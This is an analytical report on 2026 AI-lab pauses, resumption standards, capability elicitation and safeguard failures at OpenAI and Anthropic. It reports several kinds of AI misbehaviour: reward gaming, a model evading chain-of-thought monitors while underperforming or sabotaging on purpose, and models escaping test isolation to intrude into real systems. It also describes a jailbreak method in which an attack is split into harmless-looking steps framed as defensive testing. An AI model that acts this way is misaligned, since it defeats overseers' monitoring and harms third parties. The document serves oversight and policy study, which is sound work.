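On 7 August OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI paused all internal work with it that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The news site Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), called this possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

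OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a broader pause. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped its advanced models from doing research work in which they could run code or reach the internet. It then decided, workload by workload, what could safely resume. For two weeks it also halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold because OpenAI first wanted more evidence from smaller runs of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended.

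The large run restarted ten days later, on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI explained that the new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not report what the smaller runs had shown. It was still holding back some experimental runs. By then it had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, and it released the model on 3 September.

For a model at that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks, during development as well as after release. OpenAI argued that Astra's safeguards did so, and gave several kinds of evidence:

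- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor, refused 59%.
- In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, and without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of cases. Astra never did.
- OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first.
- Automatic monitors would check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looked unauthorised.

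As Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes, OpenAI accepted that the restrictions would also block some legitimate work by people trying to protect their own systems.

The first two results are comparisons with Sol, and a model can be much safer than its predecessor without being safe enough. The refusal figure also means that 8.5% of the attempts got past Astra's own training, so filters and monitors had to stop them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, gives a reason to worry about the monitors. Astra has more control than Sol over its chain of thought, the written reasoning the monitors read, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

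OpenAI responds that these tests pushed the model to misbehave, and that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. But a model could also receive fewer flags because it is better at hiding its reasoning, which makes misbehaviour harder to see. On 9 September, six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. That caveat also applies to the evidence on which OpenAI released the model.

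### After the release

At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter procedure, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, described the details. Another member of staff would write a dissenting report on each safety case, and the training team would have to answer it. Each senior reviewer could veto the run. If a newly found problem might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI would start a plan to pause every affected run.

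OpenAI appears to have stopped training again at about this time. On 29 September, 杨 (2026) reported on the technology site DoNews, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, that OpenAI had just announced a pause in training its latest model. On 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI described new offline environments for training and testing, and wrote of resuming frontier training with stronger defences. It had used its strongest models to attack the barriers, and the models had found new ways through. If the September pause covered the same kind of work as the August one, the requirements that justified the restart on 28 August lasted about a month.

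Supporters of limited release can count this as a success, because OpenAI kept looking for faults after it resumed and was willing to stop again. By 18 November it had a mechanism to halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A critic would reply that the August requirements can't have been very demanding if OpenAI had to replace them so soon.

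OpenAI has been slower to revise its written rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported the company's August announcement that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The new version had probably not appeared by 9 November, since OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed none among its entries from 7 October to that date.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic at first believed its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published on 19 August. On 31 August, Anthropic described several pauses of its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some concerned training environments, which are sets of practice tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts. Others followed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised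 access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment. Anthropic found these incidents when it reviewed past tests after OpenAI's disclosure.

| When (2026) | What Anthropic stopped or reversed | Its conditions for carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| February | Three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, after signs that the model was gaming its rewards | Go back to a version saved before the behaviour appeared, and change the environments that taught it |
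| April | All changes to production training environments, for about a month | Make environments conform to an agreed specification, and re-certify each repaired one before further use |
| Spring to early summer | Most new product features, while about 150 engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy | Each team meets strict exit criteria |
| After the incidents | Hacking tests of unreleased models inside Anthropic, briefly | Add a filter that blocks escape attempts as they happen, check recent test records, and isolate high-risk tests more strongly |
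| After the incidents | The same tests by outside partners | Partners commit to isolation, checks before each test, explicit limits in the instructions, and live monitoring |
| After the incidents | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models, for several weeks | Add a similar filter; some environments also need manual review or an updated filter |

The April re-certification comes closest to a proper standard for resuming. Anthropic checked each environment individually against a specification. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repair. It could therefore resume the sound parts of its work without waiting for the rest, as OpenAI did with its workloads.

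To test its theory of the cause, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its isolation and attacked other systems. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that faulty environments can produce serious misbehaviour, though Anthropic adds that they are not the only cause.

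The procedure had faults. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so defective environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic's security work in the spring had largely left out evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the three incidents took place. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had concentrated on some settings and left a neighbouring one exposed. It has not published the specification or the teams' exit criteria, so outsiders cannot check that they were strict.

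### A higher bar for resuming than for stopping

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, found that developers' policies set conditions for halting work when safeguards are inadequate. The policies contain much less about how to resume it. Critics have complained that OpenAI restored its long-running model under an unpublished standard. They also consider the company's Preparedness Framework circular. Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself sets. Even if its reviewers followed the procedure perfectly, outsiders would not know how much safety the company had required.

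Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed two thresholds. A developer would pause when a model crosses the first, and could resume only after meeting a second, stricter one. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as adequate protection for each dangerous capability, but there is a good statistical reason to make the second threshold stricter than the first.

Suppose a developer pauses a model after finding five or more serious unauthorised actions in 10,000 monitored tasks, repairs it, and tests it on another 10,000. If the developer may resume after finding four or fewer, a repair that leaves the true rate at five per 10,000 tasks has about a 44% chance of passing. If it may resume only after finding one or none, that chance falls to 4%, while a repair that cuts the true rate to one action in 20,000 tasks still passes 91% of the time.

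The benefit shrinks if the developer can keep trying. A useless repair that has a 4% chance of passing a single attempt has about a 19% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A developer therefore has to report its failed attempts along with the successful one.

A pause also shows that the original tests missed something, so passing them again isn't enough. But a stricter standard keeps some safe models out of use for longer. It may also discourage a developer from declaring a pause if its leaders know how hard the pause will be to end.

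### What developers can promise in advance

Developers can reply that they have to learn from use which safeguards are right. For example, OpenAI learned from its long-running model that it needed to monitor whole tasks. A standard written a year earlier might have required only checks on individual actions, and the model could have passed them. OpenAI presents its September guidelines as early lessons that it expects to change. Anthropic gave similar reasons for dropping its prespecified evaluations in 2024.

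A developer may also be unwilling to commit to a pause when its competitors have not. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that Anthropic had pledged to pause in similar circumstances but retreated from the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world would be less safe if one company stopped while its rivals raced ahead.

The point about learning is a good argument against fixing every test in advance, but a developer can still fix the rules for judging the results. If it invents a new test during a pause, it can write down the number of trials and the pass mark before running it. Aviation regulators worked out the repairs to the Boeing 737 MAX while the aircraft were grounded, but they still published what had to be done to each one before it could fly again.

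On the evidence of 2026, a published standard for resuming would contain at least the following:

1. **Scope.** The developer lists the models, activities and settings it has paused, and checks whether the same fault could occur elsewhere, including in tests with the safeguards switched off.
2. **Cause.** It explains why the failure happened and gives evidence for the explanation. OpenAI's repair of 5 July would have failed this requirement.
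3. **Test of the repair.** It includes cases that the builders of the repair have not seen, and sets the number of trials and the pass mark beforehand.
4. **Results.** It publishes the number of failures caught and missed, the number of earlier attempts, and a severity rating based on what each missed action could have done. It can leave out technical details that would help an attacker.
5. **Decision.** It names the people who may approve the restart, and gives someone outside the team enough access to check the evidence.
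6. **Return.** It restores access in stages, with a period of close monitoring at each stage and a list of events that would cause another pause.

OpenAI's September guidelines cover parts of this list, particularly the investigation of causes and the approval of runs, but Wallstreetcn's account mentions no pass marks. On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared limits for all leading developers, who would have to prove their safeguards adequate at each new level of capability. Shared limits would address the worry about competitors, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass the check. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and a pass mark published before Astra's release would have let outsiders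 judge whether the decline was acceptable.

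## When a better capability test undermines an accepted claim

OpenAI paused its long-running model after the model misbehaved. A safety claim can also lose support when nothing has gone wrong and the model hasn't changed, because someone has found a better way to test the model. The four views first differ on whether a new test of an old model counts as new evidence.

A regulator who accepts a claim that a model lacks some capability is accepting an inference from a test result, and a later discovery about the test can weaken that inference. How often this happens depends on how much capability the usual tests miss. There is also a reasonable case against reopening the claim. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine what it does, are the same as when the claim was accepted, so the fact in dispute has not changed. Critics could have asked for the harder test at the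 start, and they can always think of another one later.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

A tester who gets a model to break into a practice network has shown that it can. A failed attempt shows only that the model didn't break in with the prompts, tools and time the tester used. A small team tests for a few weeks before release, while millions of users may keep trying for years afterwards. The team's failure is therefore safe to rely on only if the team had some advantage that makes up for its size. It might use a version of the model that never refuses, or train the model further on the dangerous task.

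A model can also fail a test because of an obstacle that has little to do with the dangerous skill. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview try to attack Cooling Tower, a simulated network centred on industrial control equipment. The model could not complete the attack. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck in the parts of the network made up of ordinary computer systems.

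The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones. It recommends leaving a margin for better techniques or treating a result as valid for a limited time. However, only seven of the twelve published safety policies that METR compared in December 2025 included a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests.

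### How much more the same model can do

By 2023 researchers had many ways to improve a finished model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted them into five kinds: giving the model tools, writing better prompts, building a scaffold (a program around the model that organises its work), choosing the best of several answers, and producing better data for fine-tuning, which is a short further round of training. To compare the gains, they asked how much more training would have had the same effect:

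compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C,

where C is the computation that went into training the model, and C′ is the computation a developer would need to train an unimproved model that performs as well as the improved one. A small model called Toolformer, for example, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, and then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation, so the gain was more than 20.

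Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results, so their estimates were rough, and many of the gains applied to only one kind of task. The team suggested that developers might add safeguards before a model reaches the capability level thought dangerous.

More recent studies have measured the effect directly, often by giving models more computation while they work. This is counted in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five sets of hard tasks, with ten attempts at each task. The models could submit many answers per attempt, but received feedback on whether each answer was right in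 only half of the attempts. The researchers raised the token limits and let the models summarise their earlier work when they ran out of room.

| Tasks | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work through a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
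| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and the gain varied widely. The small gains in software engineering partly reflect the usual tests' generous token limits, which left little room for improvement. On HealthBench, extra tokens barely improved results even though the usual limit is low. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests this is because more computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

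AISI found larger effects in hacking exercises. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's time, that the model completes with 80% reliability. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's collection in May took 12 hours.

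Fine-tuning and better scaffolds can add to this. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with a downloaded model and the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end AI chip. The attacker could run the model repeatedly, allow it more steps, let it rewrite its own prompts and workflow, and train it on its own successes. Without outside help, the attacker raised the model's score on problems from a high-school hacking competition by more than 40% over the baseline. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software tasks with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot.

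METR (2026) found no similar gain in its own tests. It replaced its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. Claude Code outperformed the general-purpose scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamples, about what chance would produce, and Codex did so in 14.5%. Giving Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens also barely changed its result.

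A critic who wants to reopen a claim should therefore first check whether the model's score was still rising when the old test ran out of tokens. If it was, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If it had levelled off, more tokens are unlikely to help, though another method might. Whether the scoring is fair also depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right. That is fair for hacking, where intruders know when they have got in, but it overstates how useful a model's advice is to a novice who cannot tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

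### The arithmetic of a weak test

Suppose that a developer puts the chance that its model has some dangerous capability at 5%. It runs a test that would reveal the capability 80% of the time if the model had it, and that never raises a false alarm. The regulator will accept the claim that the model lacks the capability if the remaining chance is below 2%. The test finds nothing. If p is the chance beforehand and s is the test's detection rate, the remaining chance is

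p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p) = 0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1.0%.

The regulator accepts the claim. Later, someone shows that the test detects the capability only 40% of the time. The model's result is the same as before, but the remaining chance is now

0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95) ≈ 3.1%.

Out of 10,000 such models, 500 would have the capability. The test as first described would miss 100 of them and clear all 9,500 harmless ones, so 1 in 96 cleared models would be dangerous. The weaker test would miss 300, so about 1 in 33 cleared models would be dangerous. The claim no longer meets the regulator's limit, although nobody has shown that the model can do anything dangerous, and it most likely can't.

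Not every flaw in the test would have this effect. The remaining chance reaches 2% only when the detection rate falls to about 61%, so showing that the true rate was 70% would reveal a real fault but leave the decision unchanged. The starting figure matters as much. If it were 3%, the claim would still be acceptable even at 40% detection, and if it were 10%, the regulator should never have accepted the claim. The discovery changes the decision only for starting figures between about 3.3% and 9.3%. Since nobody can measure that figure directly, the two sides may still disagree about the claim even if they agree about the test.

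The evidence against the test may also be limited. Suppose the critic tried the test on ten models known to have the capability, and it detected the capability in four. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 12% to 74%, so the chance that the developer's model has the capability despite passing the test could be anywhere from 1.4% to 4.4%. A regulator could reasonably want more trials of the test before demanding anything of the developer.

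If the critic instead got the model to perform the dangerous task, the claim would be false regardless of prior beliefs. The demonstration is a rebutting defeater, meaning direct evidence against the claim, while the lower detection rate only undercuts the claim by weakening the evidence for it. Demonstrations still need checking, because a model may have seen the answer in training or exploited a flaw in the scoring. Suppose a new test detects the capability 80% of the time but wrongly flags 1% of harmless models. One positive result raises the chance that the model has the capability from 3.1% to about 72%, and a second success under closer monitoring would usually settle the dispute.

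The developer can close the dispute again by running the better test and finding nothing. The remaining chance then falls to about 0.6% if the two tests miss things for unrelated reasons, or to 1.0% if the new test catches everything the old one did and more, and both figures are under the limit. Repeating the old test might add nothing, because if it missed something in the model once, it may miss it again for the same reason.

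### What each view makes of the example

Someone who thinks people and institutions close disputes will ask who established the 40% figure, since the experimenters' regress applies to the new test as much as to the old one. A demonstration should end the argument faster, because both sides can see the result, such as whether the model in a hacking exercise has retrieved the hidden file.

Under the NRC's test for reopening, whether the critic succeeds depends on what the regulator decided. If it decided that the chance of the model having the capability was below 2%, the critic can show by arithmetic that the result would have been different. If it decided that the model lacks the capability, the critic has only raised the chance of error from 1% to 3%, and a different result is still far from likely. The first wording is easier to overturn but more honest, because no test could have proved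 the second. METR's comparison suggests that critics will usually face something like the second, since most developers define their capability thresholds in words.

The critic also has to show that the evidence is new. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warned that tests run with the usual token limits may understate a model's hacking ability. A critic who challenges a claim accepted after that by arguing only that the token limit was too low is repeating a known objection. A measurement of how much ability the limit hid in the specific model the claim covers would be new evidence.

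The answer is clearer when a claim is accepted provisionally. Under the European Commission's Code, a material improvement in testing methods can require a developer to update its report, and the developer, not the critic, then has to run the better test. Testing methods may improve so often that developers constantly have to update their reports. A safety margin like Buhl and colleagues' would keep smaller improvements from requiring an update.

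Supporters of limited release would ask whether to pause the model while the developer runs the new test. At 3.1% the model is probably harmless, and a full pause would be hard to justify if many people depend on it. A narrower restriction is easier to defend. If the better test works by allowing 50 million tokens per task, the developer can keep users at the old limit until the test is finished, although a determined user could get around the limit by carrying notes between sessions. A confirmed demonstration of the capability would justify a full pause unless the developer could show that its safeguards prevented users from accessing it.

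### Which gains are material

A capability gain matters only if someone who would misuse it can obtain it. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to match their testing effort to what realistic adversaries could achieve with their resources, and to consider those adversaries' alternatives. By that standard, the hacking gains from extra tokens matter, because realistic adversaries can easily afford them. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, and about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

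AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it across a threshold in a risk assessment. How much this changes depends on what the 5% means. Fifty million tokens will also pay for 25 short runs. If each run has an independent 5% chance, at least one succeeds

1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%

of the time, so the old score already implied more danger than the new one. If instead the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, 25 short runs do no better than one, and the long run has revealed something new. Real models fall in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks near its limit, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

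Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep retrying an attack on a copied program but not on a login page that locks after a few failures. A low success rate per run is therefore much more reassuring when the target is the login page.

Even an easily obtained capability gain adds little risk if other tools already offer the same help. In the formula for added harm, better elicitation raises p₁, the novice's chance of success with the model. But the same technique may also bring out more in freely available models, which would raise p₀, the chance of success without the model. For a fair re-examination, reviewers would apply the new method to the alternatives before deciding what this model adds. However, if every developer measures its model against the last one released, the capability available to everyone can rise a long way in steps that nobody counts as material.

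The capability may also be real but unavailable to users, because testers found it in a version of the model without its refusals or filters. The inability claim is then false, but the permission can stand if the developer makes a safeguard claim instead. The developer must first show that the safeguards are switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case in which they were not.

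### Few revisions on record

Evaluators revise their capability estimates fairly often. However, there appears to be no published case in which better testing of the same weights was the only reason a developer withdrew an accepted claim that a released model lacked a capability.

METR's revisions to its time-horizon estimates are the closest example of a better capability test undermining an accepted claim. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models at 50% reliability after expanding its collection from 170 tasks to 228. The horizon of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 and that of OpenAI's o3 from 94 to 121, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance. Most of the new figures lay within the old margins of error, which shows that better measurement can support an accepted claim as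 well as undermine it. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

A reasonable safety margin could cover revisions of this size. METR allowed for six months of rapid progress when it judged that further development of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk, though it also relied on what OpenAI had told it about elicitation. At METR's estimate of one doubling every 131 days, a 55% rise like GPT-5's equals about 83 days of progress, less than half of that six-month margin.

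AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. An earlier version had failed, but because the model had changed, the result does not show whether that version could have succeeded with better elicitation. AISI also explains that it keeps its standard test at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, knowing that this understates what they can do. A developer would therefore be wrong to use the standard test's result as an upper bound in a safety case.

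Anthropic cited recent incidents involving its models when it raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" in August, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does acknowledge that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, so it treats that inability claim as open to revision. Cases may be scarce partly because old models are withdrawn. METR left some out of its January exercise because they were no longer publicly available, and nobody outside the developer can retest a withdrawn model.

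### Weights that anyone can download

A regulator can act on a failed claim only if it can still change the permission based on that claim. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and run it without the developer's filters. Reopening the claim can still help warn defenders and inform decisions about the next model, but the regulator cannot recall the copies.

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as it feared attackers would (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and for hacking, it used competition exercises. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, which was itself below the "High" capability level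 in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, another downloadable model already scored as well or nearly as well. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned version of the larger model had not reached the High level.

This result is much stronger evidence than an ordinary failed test, because OpenAI had better training methods than most attackers. But it covers only the methods and tools of 2025, and attackers can apply later ones to the same weights. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have extended the original developer's responsibility to versions of a model that others had fine-tuned using up to a set amount of computation.

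A developer that cannot reverse its decision should ask whether the claim would survive if the test turned out to be half as good as it seemed. The claim in the example would not, even with a better test. If a test believed to be perfect later proved to catch only half of capable models, the chance that the model is capable would be 2.6%, still above the 2% limit. The developer would have to start with a lower chance before testing, for instance by publishing only models clearly weaker than those already available. It could also offer the model through its own servers first, pay outsiders to try to get higher test scores from it, and publish the weights only after the scores stopped rising.

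## When misuse, incidents or safeguard failures undermine an accepted claim

Once a model is in use, evidence about its safety comes from misuse, filter failures and accidents as well as from tests. Each such event counts only against particular claims, so it does not always prove that the developer was wrong to call the model safe. Which claims it counts against depends largely on what safeguards were running at the time.

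If a customer tricks a model into helping with a break-in, that counts against a safeguard claim. It counts against an inability claim only if the developer had said the model could not give such help. If a model does damage in a test that the developer ran with the filters off, the damage counts against the claims that the model behaves acceptably without filters and that the test was contained, meaning nothing in it could reach the outside world. The filters have not failed, and the damage has no direct bearing on the product that customers use with the filters on.

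| Event | Claims it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A user gets past the safeguards and misuses the model | The safeguard claim | How often this happens |
| The safeguards are off by mistake for some users | The claim that the safeguards cover everyone | Whether anyone took advantage |
| A model does harm in a test with the safeguards deliberately off | Claims about behaviour and containment | Whether the safeguards would have stopped it |
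| Another company's model causes an accident | Assumptions that both companies make | Whether the same thing has happened here |

Even an incident of the kind a claim covers may not disprove a claim about a rate. That depends on the number of attempts, which is usually unknown. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop at least 99% of serious attempts at misuse, and investigators find three that succeeded. If there were 50 attempts, the chance of three or more successes would be at most about 1.4% if the claim were true, so the claim is probably false. If there were 500, the claim would allow for an average of five successes, so the safeguards did better than promised.

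### Misuse after release

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, and said that people stepped in at a handful of decisions. The hackers got around the model's safety training by splitting the attack into harmless-looking steps and presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm.

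The campaign was strong evidence against any claim that safeguards kept skilled attackers from using Claude. But Anthropic appears not to have changed any accepted risk rating in response, because it had none that covered hacking. It published its first Risk Report in February 2026, and its second, in August, dealt with misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz finds the omission of hacking odd. He understands the argument that hacking alone is not catastrophic enough to qualify, but thinks that in practice a developer has to deal with it. Misuse can lead a developer to improve its safeguards, as Anthropic said it had done, but it cannot reopen a rating that the developer has not yet published.

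In a case that did fall under a rated risk, Anthropic reported on 10 September 2026 that it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) describes five case studies in which users got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. One user wanted help with a grant application to study how the chikungunya virus might spread more easily and evade immunity. Others worked on bird flu, the group of viruses that includes smallpox, and venom toxins. Anthropic's report also covered cyberattacks and surveillance, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026).

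Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity, a rate of more than 400 a year if it held. This seems to affect N, the number of people who try, in the formula for added harm. But Anthropic could not tell whether any of the people involved meant harm, and those in the case studies were working scientists. A trained virologist may gain less from a model than a novice would, or may be able to use its help for something a novice could never attempt. The finding therefore has little bearing on a claim that the model gives novices no serious help, and more on a claim that the safeguards keep experts from dangerous work.

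The users got past Anthropic's first layer of safeguards, its regional controls and refusals, before its investigators caught them with a second. The case therefore supports a developer's claim that it can find and remove such users, but not a claim that it can keep them out. Anthropic does not appear to have changed its biological risk ratings in response. Its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, would be the natural place to explain what the 35 efforts mean for those ratings.

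### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic revised a rating after finding that some of its classifiers had not been running. In May 2025 it began releasing models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Constantin reports that, until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers for use in training. About 50,000 people had access, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations. They produced around 133 million exchanges.

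The cause was a setting meant only for Anthropic's internal use. It switched off the blocking and stopped the system from recording suspicious traffic or sending it to reviewers, so no alert could reveal the fault. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors, and many vendors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated would-be attacker. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for instance in red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into harmful answers to find its weaknesses).

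The false claim here was a premise, that the filters covered everyone who used the models. Anthropic's February Risk Report had not considered the contractors' platforms at all. The discovery rebutted the premise but only undercut the conclusion that the biological risk was very low, because the contractors might all have been harmless. To find out, Anthropic carried out a look-back review, a search of past records for problems missed when a claim was accepted. It had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written during the eleven months:

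1. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.
2. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms.
3. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises.
4. Staff read the 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random.

They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have served either peaceful or harmful ends. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

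The review is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors. If there had been five dangerous conversations and the model recognised only half of such conversations, it would have had about a 3% chance of missing all five, assuming its misses were unrelated. The review is weaker evidence about the malicious red-teamer Anthropic had in mind when it mentioned red-teaming jobs. That person's requests would look like other red-teamers' requests, so they would have ended up among the 378 flagged transcripts from the exercises. If the random sample came from those 378, it had about an 8% chance of including any particular transcript. Reading all 378 would have taken a few days' work.

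A second failure on the same platforms did involve people breaking the rules. An outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

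Anthropic then corrected its published rating of the biological risk that its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". Few developers have publicly revised an old rating. Anthropic reasoned that one such gap made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely, so the correction does not depend on finding a victim or a culprit. If a company wrongly believed for eleven months that its filters covered all its traffic, its other statements about where its safeguards run deserve less confidence until someone has checked them.

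### Searching after another company's incident

An incident at one company can undermine another company's safety claim when both rely on the same assumption. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026, Anthropic had reason to doubt that its own hacking tests were sealed off from the internet. Unlike the European Commission's Code, Anthropic's policy does not call for a review after another company's incident, but Anthropic began reviewing its past tests on 23 July. It described the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

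Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. It found signs on the first day that some had, and on the second day it identified the three incidents, involving six runs, in which models working on hacking exercises broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company whose test environment Anthropic was using. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

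The search succeeded partly because Anthropic defined it broadly. OpenAI's models had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. A review that looked only for that flaw, or only for escapes from a sealed environment, could have missed Anthropic's incidents, in which the models already had a way out.

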